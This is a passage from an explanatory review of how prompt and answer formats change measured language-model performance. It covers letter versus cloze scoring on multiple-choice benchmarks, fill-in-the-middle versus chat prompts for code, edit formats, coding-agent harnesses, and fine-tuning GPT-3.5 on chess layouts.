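Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, ran both methods on 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They used eight common benchmarks, no solved examples, and cloze scores divided by the number of tokens. These are the averages over all 22 models:

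| Test | Letter | Cloze | Letter minus cloze (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science, harder) | 77.8% | 41.5% | +36.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday facts) | 69.4% | 39.7% | +29.7 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 73.5% | 43.9% | +29.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science, easier) | 89.1% | 62.6% | +26.5 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 63.6% | 40.1% | +23.5 |
| WinoGrande (who or what a sentence refers to) | 58.1% | 65.6% | −7.5 |
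| PIQA (how to do practical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag (best ending for a text) | 34.4% | 70.8% | −36.4 |

HellaSwag has four options, so the letter score of 34.4% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Anyone who ran only the letter version would conclude that these models can barely recognize a sensible ending.

Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of text each test resembles. A HellaSwag item is the start of a story or a set of instructions, and the right option is the text that comes next, which is what pretraining teaches a model to predict. Stories don't normally come with four lettered continuations. Exam questions on the web sometimes appear with lettered options, so MMLU's letter layout is already a format found in pretraining data.

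Exam questions also tend to depend on their options. "Which of the following is a renewable source of energy?" has many correct answers, and a model that can't see the list may give most of its probability to "wind" when the exam offers only "solar". An option such as "none of the above" makes no sense unless the others are visible. The cloze prompts may also have been weaker than necessary. In the MMLU example that Lee and colleagues print, the option follows the question mark with no "Answer:" in between. The missing "Answer:" can't explain the whole gap, because Gu and colleagues included it, along with five solved examples, and Llama 3 70B still scored only 69.0% on ARC-Challenge by cloze, against 93.7% by letter.

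Lee and colleagues then added 1, 2, 5 or 10 solved examples to the prompts. The examples helped mostly in the format that suited a test less, so the gap between formats shrank. Even with ten examples, models often scored lower in that format than they could in the better one. Stronger models seem to need less help. In the five-example tests by Gu and colleagues, the best base models did about as well on HellaSwag by picking a letter as by cloze.

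### Choosing a format for each question

A test can contain both kinds of question, so Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier to choose the format for each question. They trained one version on labels from human rules, which assigned a question to cloze scoring only if an option could be joined to it to make a coherent statement. They trained another on the model's own results, labeling each question with the format in which the model had chosen the right answer, or had chosen it more confidently.

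The baseline for both versions was whichever single format scored better on the whole test. The human rules almost always did worse than this baseline, by 17 points on average on OpenBookQA, 8 on MMLU and 6 on PIQA. The version trained on the models' results gained 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA. Its other scores changed by about a point or less, with a slight drop on MMLU.

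These gains are probably inflated because, according to the paper, the classifier's input includes the index of the correct answer along with the question and options. If a model always picked A under letter scoring on a two-option test, the classifier could send every question whose answer is A to letter scoring and the rest to cloze scoring. If half the answers were A, the model would get that half right and, by guessing, half of the rest, for a total of 75%. On WinoGrande, Qwen3 0.6B went from 52.9% to 81.2%, a surprisingly large jump for a model that had been close to guessing in both formats.

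The large gains also occurred only on the three tests where letter scoring was weak, which is where a bias toward one letter would matter most. On SocialIQA, a ninth benchmark that the classifier had not been trained on, the average gain was 0.07 points. The failure of the human rules is more believable, and it suggests that people can't reliably tell from a question's grammar which format will suit a model, although the broad difference between exams and stories is clear.

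### Models learn late to answer by letter

Under OLMES, the standard that Gu and colleagues proposed, the tester runs every model in both formats and reports the higher score. OLMES also specifies the wording, five hand-picked examples and the normalization rule for each of ten tests.

Running both formats matters because weak base models can't yet use the letters. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest 8 of the 15 models scored close to chance by letter but above chance by cloze. Gu and colleagues also followed OLMo-7B-0424 through its training. For roughly the first 400 billion tokens, its letter score on MMLU was no better than guessing, while its cloze score was already rising. After that, the letter score climbed past the cloze score, which levelled off. A developer who watched only the letter score would have seen no learning for a long time and then a sudden new ability, although the model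 had been learning the facts all along.

Mixed formats had also made published comparisons unreliable. On Hugging Face's public leaderboard, which used cloze scoring for ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% and Llama 3 8B scored 60.2%. Meta, which scored the model's choice of answer letter, reported 67.6% and 78.6%. The newer model therefore led by 0.8 points on the leaderboard and by 11 points in Meta's results.

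Reporting the higher of two scores lets chance inflate the result, but only slightly, because every test has at least 500 questions. A bigger limitation is that two models' scores may come from different formats. This is reasonable for estimating how much each model knows, but it hides that one of them can't yet answer questions by picking a letter.

### How developers test base models now

The Allen Institute for AI, which created OLMES, uses the rule for its own models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), its report on the OLMo 2 family, gives the score from the better of the two formats for each multiple-choice test.

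Developers of small models have moved further towards cloze scoring. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025) asked researchers to design tests that work early in training. It supplied a cloze version of MMLU as the baseline because models typically don't learn to answer by letter until late in training, for example after a trillion tokens. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, the organizers' later account, reports that switching to cloze was enough to recover useful learning curves. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses cloze to score models with 200 million to 3 billion weights on 21 groups of tasks. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) leaves letter-format MMLU out of its main results because every model with a billion weights scored at chance.

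A model with one billion weights may be too small to learn to answer by letter at all in ordinary pretraining. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 1B scored 26.9% on MMLU when answering by letter after 4 trillion tokens of training, ten times as many as the 7B model had seen by the time it had started to improve. Its predecessor, OLMo-1B, scored 33.4% in the OLMES results, but with the cloze format, so comparing the two scores directly would make the newer model seem to know less.

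For the smallest models, some developers no longer ask which option wins. They measure how well the model predicts the correct answer, in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer) / (number of bytes in the answer)

Lower bits per byte is better, and the measure changes smoothly as a model improves, whereas accuracy changes only when the right option overtakes a wrong one. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute chose training data by training many models of just 30 million weights on different mixtures and comparing their bits per byte. For full-sized models, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports multiple-choice scores alongside results for generated answers, mathematics and code.

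Developers still don't agree on how to adjust for answer length. *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* (2026) divides an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens on HellaSwag and PIQA and by its number of characters on ARC-Easy, while OLMES prescribes characters for all three. HellaSwag scores from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable, even when the papers all used cloze scoring.

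### Reading probabilities or asking about language

Linguists had encountered another form of the same problem. To find out whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects, a tester can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". Or the tester can quote those words in a question and ask which word is most likely to come next. The second prompt also tests whether the model can understand and answer a question about language.

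Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two approaches on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, pick the more plausible of two words, judge single sentences, and choose the better of two sentences. For each task, they used one direct measurement and three ways of prompting the model for an answer.

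The direct measurement gave the best results, with a few exceptions such as the two GPT-3.5 models on plausible words. Models did better when they could compare two sentences than when they judged one at a time. The less a question resembled ordinary next-word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct measurement. Other researchers had concluded from prompts that GPT-3 lacked a basic understanding of language, but Hu and Levy argued that failures on prompts can't be conclusive. Hu and Levy used only three kinds of question and no solved examples, so better prompts might have narrowed the gap with the direct measurement.

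Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed an explanation from child psychology. A young child may fail a test because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember, despite having the ability the test is meant to measure. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. If language models are similar, demanding tests should lower the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones.

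They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion weights on four tasks, each in an easier and a more demanding form. For number puzzles and trick questions, the easier form compared the probabilities of given answers and the harder one required the model to write the answer. For word prediction and grammar, the easier form read probabilities directly and the harder one asked a question. On the three tasks scored by accuracy, they measured the demand gap as a difference in log odds:

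gap = ln(p_easy / (1 − p_easy)) − ln(p_hard / (1 − p_hard))

Here p is the share of correct answers. If a model scores 80% on the easier form and 60% on the harder one, the gap is about 0.98.

The gap generally shrank as models grew. The evidence for this trend is good for number puzzles and word prediction but weaker for grammar (p = 0.046), and the trend was not significant for trick questions. On several tasks, however, the gap stayed flat as Pythia models grew. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten stages of training, and on both tasks they tried, the model showed the ability earlier when tested in the easier form. Similarly, progress on MMLU appeared earlier with cloze scoring than with letter scoring.

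### Later tests with stronger models

In later tests, asking the model often gave better results than direct measurement, which shouldn't happen if asking only makes the task harder. In that case, the added difficulty should stop mattering once models are strong enough, but asking should at best match direct measurement.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on about a thousand pairs of sentences, one good and one bad. Comparing the sentences' probabilities worked better than asking the model about them below 70 billion weights, but worse from 70 billion upwards. The two methods disagreed about individual sentences more than their high accuracy would suggest, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no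 better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues conclude that models answer questions about language from knowledge that is real but distinct from what they use to predict text, which would mean that neither method is simply a noisier version of the other.

The crossover has since moved to smaller models. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested 17 post-trained models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest with 35 billion weights. The test used sentences whose truth depends on which word is emphasized. If Anna gave both Ben and Carla tea and gave Ben nothing else, then "Anna only gave Ben TEA" is true and "Anna only gave BEN tea" is false. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

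Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences scored above chance for every model, and for the smaller models it also scored higher than asking them to choose between the sentences. But Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3% when asked to choose, well above its result from probabilities. Pasternak suggests that these models rarely produce unexplained capitals or bold tags, so both sentences get a low probability for reasons unrelated to meaning. This matters less when the model only has to read the sentences.

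To test the explanation, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random strings of symbols, which a model should be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but more for the one that compares probabilities. Asking for a choice was significantly better in 12 of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from 5 with the usual markers. Asking for a yes or no about one sentence at a time worked badly throughout, and with the random symbols it was close to guessing.

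Pasternak measured the sentences' probabilities as replies in an assistant's turn. A chat model has probably learned to write in a fairly uniform style there. Odd markers might have less effect on a base model continuing raw text, but the study included no base models. Hu and Levy's warning about failed prompts still holds, especially for small models. Given the new results, a poor result from probabilities isn't conclusive either if the text is in a style the model would seldom produce.

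### Does cloze scoring reward fluent text?

A model could also do well under cloze scoring without knowing the answer. If the wrong options are clumsily worded and the right one is good English, the right one will be more probable whatever the question is. Scoring the options without the question would test for this.

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, tested ten models on HellaSwag with and without the question. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Llama 3.2 1B chose correctly 62% of the time with the question and 47% without it, when guessing would give 25%. Models can beat guessing without the question because people wrote the correct endings, while an early GPT model from 2018 wrote the wrong ones. Chizhov and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to inspect all 10,042 items, and it flagged implausible wrong options in 85%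 of them.

The length of the endings also affects accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% of the time otherwise, even though the scores were averages per token. Later tokens are easier to predict because more text precedes them, so long endings tend to have better averages. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens did not remove the link with length.

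The objection is therefore right about HellaSwag, but the test is at least as much to blame as the scoring. Chizhov and colleagues also showed all four options to the post-trained version of Qwen 2.5 32B and had it write the number of the best one. It was right 92% of the time with the question and 70% without. Under cloze scoring, Qwen 2.5 32B got 84% with the question and 62% without. The question added 22 points under both methods, so switching to numbered options did nothing to stop the model from spotting the badly written endings.

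The effect of removing the question varies across other tests. Gemma 3 12B's score on PIQA fell only from 86% to 77%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. Its score on WinoGrande fell from 59% to 50%, so the options alone didn't help it find the answer.

Brown and colleagues' correction should remove much of the advantage of fluent wording. On HellaSwag, it was not the best rule for any of the 15 models, as expected if part of the usual score comes from fluency. Gu and colleagues chose their rules mainly by which gave the highest scores, and on a flawed test that method can select the rule under which the flaw raises scores the most.

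On factual exams the bias more often lowers the model's score, because a right answer in unusual words can lose to a wrong one in common words. Any model that can use the letters scores far lower on MMLU and ARC in cloze format than in letter format. The 22 models' average of 70.8% on HellaSwag probably overstates their common sense, while their average of 40.1% on MMLU understates their knowledge of the exam subjects.

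## Code as a file to complete and code as a request

Programming tests avoid some of the scoring problems of multiple choice, because software can run the code a model writes and check the result. But testers still have to decide how to present the task. Because source files are common in pretraining text, testers can present it as an unfinished file as easily as a message to an assistant.

### A file, a gap and a request

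Suppose the task is to count the vowels in a text. As a document, the prompt is the top of a Python file:

```
def count_vowels(text):
    """Return the number of vowels in text.

    >>> count_vowels("banana")
    3
    """
```

The part in triple quotes is a docstring, which describes what a function does. The description is complete and the code hasn't started, so the natural continuation is the function's body.

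In the second version, most of the function already exists and one line is missing:

```
def count_vowels(text):
    total = 0
    for letter in text:
        (missing line)
            total += 1
    return total
```

Many lines could follow the first three, but the indented line after the gap shows that the missing one must be a condition, such as `if letter in "aeiou":`. A model that continues the text from the top doesn't have the indented line in its input.

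As a chat message, the task is a request:

> Write a Python function count_vowels(text) that returns the number of vowels in a text.

When a tester asks for code in a chat, the reply may contain an introduction and an explanation as well as the code, so the testing program has to extract the code. The tester can also paste a function with a missing line into the message and ask for only that line.

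### How models learn to fill a gap

Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, taught models to use the text on both sides of a gap by rearranging part of the training data. They cut a document at two random points, moved the middle part to the end and put a special marker in front of each part:

> beginning, middle, end → beginning, end, middle

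In this method, called fill-in-the-middle (FIM), the model then trains on the rearranged text by ordinary next-token prediction, so it has read the text on both sides before it reaches the middle. The model learns to stop where the middle joins the rest because a token marks the end of the document. To fill a gap in a real file, a program sends the code before the gap, the code after it and the marker for the middle, and the model writes the missing part.

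Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, up to 6.9 billion weights, with and without FIM. The FIM models saw half of their documents rearranged but predicted ordinary text as well as the others. Teaching FIM after pretraining took much more computing to get similar results. According to *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* (2025), FIM has become a defining feature of code models. Programmers don't write files in the rearranged order, but these models have seen so many rearranged files that FIM is a pretraining-native format for them.

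### Gaps in chip designs

*RuC* (Ayguadé Domingo, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2026) compared FIM with chat on SystemVerilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Its software uses the language's grammar to remove one complete unit from a design, ranging from a single assignment to a block of 30 or 40 lines. The format comparison used circuits from Tiny Tapeout, which has open-source designs manufactured. It covered up to 856 gaps across nine kinds of unit, with at most 100 examples of each.

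The FIM prompts used each model's own markers. The chat prompts put a placeholder in the gap and asked for code to replace it. A program inserted the model's code into the file and checked the syntax. A solver then looked for inputs on which the new circuit behaved differently from the original.

The last column below divides the share of correct completions by the share with valid syntax.

| Model | Version | Format | Valid syntax | Correct function | Correct among valid |
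|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | Base | FIM | 90.1% | 60.2% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | Post-trained | FIM | 61.2% | 49.2% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | Post-trained | Chat | 79.3% | 58.9% | 74% |
| Seed Coder 8B | Base | FIM | 74.7% | 58.6% | 78% |
| Seed Coder 8B | Post-trained | FIM | 46.3% | 36.3% | 78% |
| Seed Coder 8B | Post-trained | Chat | 38.3% | 23.6% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | Post-trained | FIM | 93.5% | 74.0% | 79% |
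| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | Post-trained | Chat | 92.2% | 73.9% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | Post-trained | FIM | 83.0% | 48.3% | 58% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | Post-trained | Chat | 65.5% | 46.5% | 71% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | Post-trained | FIM | 98.4% | 76.7% | 78% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | Post-trained | Chat | 91.7% | 71.0% | 77% |

Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues conclude that FIM is the most effective format, and each of the five models did get its best result with FIM. The results for the post-trained versions alone are more mixed. FIM was clearly better for Qwen3 Coder 480B and Seed Coder, while chat was clearly better for Qwen2.5 Coder. DeepSeek's two scores were nearly equal, and the 1.8-point difference for Qwen3 Coder 30B could easily be chance with this many gaps.

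Their explanation is that FIM matches the models' pretraining, and that instruction tuning can weaken the skill. Results from the two models whose base versions were also tested fit this explanation. With FIM prompts, post-training lowered Qwen2.5 Coder's score by 11 points and Seed Coder's by 22. But familiarity from pretraining doesn't explain why the post-trained Qwen2.5 Coder scored almost ten points higher in chat.

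The syntax scores suggest that this model could probably still work out the circuits but had become worse at writing text that fits exactly into a gap. With FIM, only 61% of its completions were valid code once inserted, compared with 79% in chat. The valid FIM completions were correct at least as often as the chat ones, although they may have come from easier gaps. Chat training had given the model another way to answer, which worked better. Seed Coder's post-training also hurt its FIM results, but its chat results were even worse.

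Validity also accounts for nearly all of Qwen3 Coder 480B's gap between formats, since about the same share of valid completions were correct in both. But Qwen3 Coder 30B wrote far more valid code with FIM and hardly any more correct code, so validity doesn't explain everything. The researchers did not test base models in chat, so the crossed design is incomplete.

### What goes wrong after post-training

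Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* that instruction tuning hurts infilling because its training examples are complete answers from an assistant. When a tuned model has to fill a gap, it may repeat the code that follows or add something unrelated. Even a correct line will usually fail the test if the model then repeats the rest of the function.

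*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pairs of base and post-trained code models. On SAFIM, a set of 17,720 gaps to fill in code in four programming languages, six of the seven post-trained models scored lower than their base versions with the same fill-in-the-middle (FIM) format. DeepSeek-Coder 33B scored 64.3% before post-training and 11.0% after. The researchers also read samples of failed SAFIM answers from the 6.7B version of DeepSeek-Coder and found extra code in 10% of the base model's failures and 58% of the post-trained model's.

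The same study's results for DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval Infilling, a smaller test, are hard to use. The two smaller models get much worse after post-training according to the reported scores, but better according to the task-by-task counts.

Post-training helped when the missing code came with a description. Chang and colleagues made two tests from the same 100 Python classes. When one line was missing, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's score fell from 79.9% to 74.9% after post-training. When a whole method was missing and a docstring described it, the score rose from 35.9% to 58.3%. Part of this gain probably came from cleaner output, because about half of the base model's sampled failures on the second test had prose mixed in with the code.

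A different chat format can recover much of the lost performance. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Completion to Editing*, had chat models fill gaps in two ways. One was a plain request for the missing code, for which they report the best of three wordings. The other was a search-and-replace edit, in which the model copies the lines around the gap and then writes them again with the gap filled. These are the average SAFIM scores:

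| Model | Base model, FIM | Chat model, plain request | Chat model, search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 70.0% | 38.5% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.6% | 60.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | – | 69.6% | 73.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 72.0% | 74.4% |

The chat model's weights are the same in the last two columns. For DeepSeek-V3, the edit format recovered about 14 of the 20 points between the base model and the plain chat request, so most of that gap didn't reflect a lost ability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that edits resemble the records of code changes in pretraining data. Copying the nearby lines may also help, as repeating the whole game helped GPT-4o at chess.

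They designed the search-and-replace method themselves, and they capped replies at 256 tokens, which may have hurt chatty replies to the plain request. The method worked badly for Google's Gemini models, which often failed to copy the lines exactly or left out the marker for the gap. The choice made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4, the stronger of the two commercial models in the table.

### When the request contains less information

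Replacing a docstring with a chat request often removes information as well as changing the framing. The benchmark BigCodeBench has two versions of each of its 1,140 Python tasks. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) describes the Complete version as a detailed docstring with parameter types, usage examples and notes, and the Instruct version as a shorter request like one a person might type. A model may fail on Instruct because the request omits a special case that the hidden tests check, and a human programmer might fail for the same reason.

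Chang and colleagues' results make it possible to partly separate the two effects. The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on public instruction data in two stages and tested it on both versions of BigCodeBench at 12 points during training.

| Point in training | Complete | Instruct | Complete minus Instruct (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the first stage | 38.0% | 36.1% | +1.9 |
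| End of the first stage | 38.2% | 35.1% | +3.1 |
| Early in the second stage | 31.9% | 34.3% | −2.4 |
| End of the second stage | 27.9% | 33.3% | −5.4 |

The Instruct requests leave out the same information at every checkpoint, so the missing information can't explain why the gap reversed. The training must have changed how well the model handled each format. Its Instruct score stayed between 33% and 36%, while its ability to work from the long docstring declined. Scores sometimes jumped by six points between neighbouring checkpoints, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but the Complete score was below the Instruct score at all five checkpoints in the second stage.

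Alibaba's own post-trained version of the model scored 46.5% on Complete, compared with 39.7% for the base model, so this decline isn't a general effect of post-training. The results don't show how many points a model loses because of the missing information. To measure that, a tester would have to put the full docstring into a chat message and the shortened request into a docstring, and run all four combinations on the same model.

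### Code inside JSON

The format of the answer can matter as much as the format of the question. The makers of Aider, an open-source coding tool, asked four models to solve 133 Python exercises and return the whole file either as plain markdown or inside JSON. Aider's *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON* (2024) reports that every model did worse with JSON. In a post with the same title, Willison (2024) lists the averages over five runs, including these:

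| Model | Markdown | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder V2 | 60.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 60.0% | 59.6% |

When a model writes code inside JSON, it has to write line breaks and quotation marks as special sequences, and it is easy to get these wrong. One GPT-4o program failed because of the apostrophe in "There'll" in a line of song lyrics. The JSON was usually valid, so checking the reply's outer format would have missed such errors. OpenAI's strict mode, which guarantees valid JSON, didn't help.

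Claude made no such syntax errors in either format and still lost six points. Aider suggests that the formatting takes capacity away from solving the problem. But the JSON version also asked for an explanation or plan in a separate field, which may itself have affected the scores. These models are more than two years old, and developers have since trained their models heavily to call tools, often with JSON, so the penalty may well be smaller now.

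### Changing a file instead of writing one

Most work on real software consists of changing existing files. A model can return the whole file, which is reliable but uses many tokens when the file is long. It can give a search-and-replace edit, which fails if the text it searches for doesn't match the file. Or it can write a unified diff, the format programmers use to record changes, which requires correct line numbers.

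The choice of edit format often matters little for a capable model. *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on Aider's exercises. The model scored 67.6% with whole files, 65.8% with search-and-replace and 64.0% with unified diffs. These percentages are consistent with a set of 225 exercises, which would give each score a standard error of about three points, so the differences could be due to chance.

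A badly matched format can still hide almost all of a model's ability. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, the security researcher Can Bölük, writing as _can1357 (2026), changed only the editing tool. He put 180 small bugs into files from React, a JavaScript library, and gave 16 models three attempts at fixing each one. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 6.7% with a patch format modelled on OpenAI's and 68.3% with Bölük's own tool, which labels every line with a short code so that the model doesn't have to copy old text. Half of the patches from Grok 4, a larger model, could not be applied.

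Such an edit is another kind of parse failure. The results are strong evidence that the 6.7% score didn't measure Grok Code Fast 1's ability to fix bugs, but only weak evidence that Bölük's tool is the best one, because he was testing his own invention on simple bugs from a single codebase. Some testers now report format failures separately. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* gives both the pass rate and the share of exercises in which a model followed the required edit format.

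The best format may also depend on the kind of edit. *SWE-Edit* (2026) recommends search-and-replace for local changes and rewriting the whole file for complex restructuring. *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026) similarly found that a model trained to write diffs was competitive on short, local edits but weak on longer ones.

### Coding agents in 2026

A coding agent is a chat model inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions and tools and shortens the conversation when it grows too long. The model still uses the chat template, but it can also open real files, edit them, run the tests and try again. An edit that doesn't apply therefore often leads to another attempt instead of a failed task. In *CODESTRUCT* (2026), taking away a specialized editing tool and leaving GPT-5-mini with plain text replacement lowered its accuracy by only 1.4 points but raised its costs by 38.7%.

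The best recent comparison of whole harnesses is by Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, to see how much scores vary by chance. Four of the models took the larger part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects. Two numbers in a cell are two runs:

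| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% |

No harness was best for every model. Liu and Han compared two harnesses on the same model 12 times, and in eight of those comparisons they could rule out a true gap of more than five points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored so high that there was little room for a difference, but its scores were also close on the 45 hardest tasks, where it solved 36 to 38 in every harness. On those tasks, changing the harness changed about as many individual results as rerunning the same one.

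A few combinations did differ. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the others. The lower scores coincided with replies that reached the length limit, which OpenCode doesn't let the model continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

Other studies from 2026 mostly agree. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found gaps of up to eight points between harnesses for the same model, though most could be due to chance. It also found up to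 a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task.

The gaps are larger for some older models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% with a fuller set of tools, while Gemini 3 Pro's scores with mini-SWE-agent and with Google's own harness were only two points apart. These scores weren't always measured under the same settings, so they are only weak evidence that newer models depend less on the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives a more recent counterexample, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

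Some of the largest published gaps reflect how well a harness was connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% when minimally connected and 73.4% when fully connected.

All of these harnesses use chat, so the comparisons don't test whether an agent would do better if it were given files to continue as raw text. The FIM results matter more for autocomplete in a code editor, where the model gets one chance to fill a gap, and for tests that allow only one reply. For a strong agent that can retry, the harness now seems to affect cost more than success, as long as its editing tool suits the model. That match can depend on training. Liu and Han also cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one harness's records lost as much as 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less.

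## Whether fine-tuning or prompt search closes the gap

If a prompt format hides an ability, fine-tuning or prompt search might recover it without the evaluator having to guess the right format. Fine-tuning trains the model a little further on examples of the task. In prompt search, a program tries many prompts and keeps the one that scores best. Both methods rely on the skill already being in the weights, so that a modest amount of training or search brings it out from any sensible starting format.

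In the notation used earlier, let M_f be the model after fine-tuning on examples in format f. For any two reasonable formats f and f′ that carry the same information, the assumption is:

S(M_f, f, g) ≈ S(M_f′, f′, g)

If fine-tuning closes the gap between formats, a developer can choose one format, fine-tune the model and treat the resulting score as close to the highest anyone could get from it at similar cost. Theodore Chapman tested this assumption on chess in June 2024 and concluded that it was wrong, in a post originally titled *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*.

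### Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on two chess layouts

Chapman tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat version of GPT-3.5. The chess positions came from about 6,000 human games on Lichess, about 500 games Stockfish played against itself at different strength settings, and about 300 games played by OpenAI's own models. A program picked a random point in each game, from the third turn on, and prompted the model for the next move at temperature 1.

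The main measure was the share of moves that were illegal. For legal moves, Chapman also calculated regret, which is how much worse the position became than if Stockfish had moved:

regret(m) = V(position after Stockfish's move) − V(position after m)

V is Stockfish's evaluation from the side of the player who moved.

The prompts were of two kinds. In single-block prompts, a system message usually described the model as a chess tutor, one user message contained all the moves so far in SAN, and the model replied with the next move. In turn-by-turn prompts, the user and the assistant alternated, with one move per message. One of these replaced SAN with phrases such as "pawn to e4".

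Before any fine-tuning, the wording of single-block prompts mattered a lot. Repeating the task at the end of the user's message greatly improved the results, while removing the request to play at 2000 Elo hardly changed them. Adding examples of correct output made the model much worse. This may be partly because one of the three examples, "aRxd3#", was malformed (the correct SAN is "Raxd3#").

Among the prompts that nearly always produced something that could be a chess move, the best led to illegal moves about 5% of the time and the worst a little over 25%. The completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, continuing a PGN record, made illegal moves about 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black. If errors were independent, a player with a 5% error rate would make 30 moves without an illegal one about 21% of the time, and a player with a 0.25% error rate would do so about 93% of the time.

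As in Acher's comparison, both the model and the layout differed. Only the completion model's prompt had a header, which named Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi as the players and listed a win for the side the model was playing. Acher had found that famous names made little difference to the completion model.

The chat model also chose its legal moves well. With the best prompts, its average regret was statistically indistinguishable from the completion model's. But to compare prompts fairly, Chapman had to leave out every position where any prompt produced an illegal move, and those were probably the harder positions.

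Chapman then fine-tuned the chat model separately on each prompt with a best-of-N method, in which the model proposes N answers and is trained on the best one. Afterwards, the single-block versions had similar illegal-move rates and usually chose the same move.

Fine-tuning removed the effect of the wording but not the effect of splitting the game into messages. The turn-by-turn versions formed a second cluster with clearly more illegal moves. They also had higher regret, though this difference was weaker. They agreed with the fine-tuned single-block models even less often than the single-block prompts had before fine-tuning, so the training had not made the two groups play alike. No fine-tuned version followed the rules as reliably as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

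### Was the training strong enough?

Fabien Roger, who had just co-written a study of fine-tuning and hidden abilities, objected in the comments that the title claimed too much. He suggested that Chapman might not have trained the model enough. He also argued that GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge amount of chess in exactly this notation, so the result might be specific to this model and this game. He compared the result to GPT-4 becoming less capable when it has to write in base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

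He also asked how large N was, how many examples Chapman had used, and whether there had been more than one training run per prompt, because results can vary a lot between runs. He suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service might adjust the model only through a small add-on that was too weak for the task.

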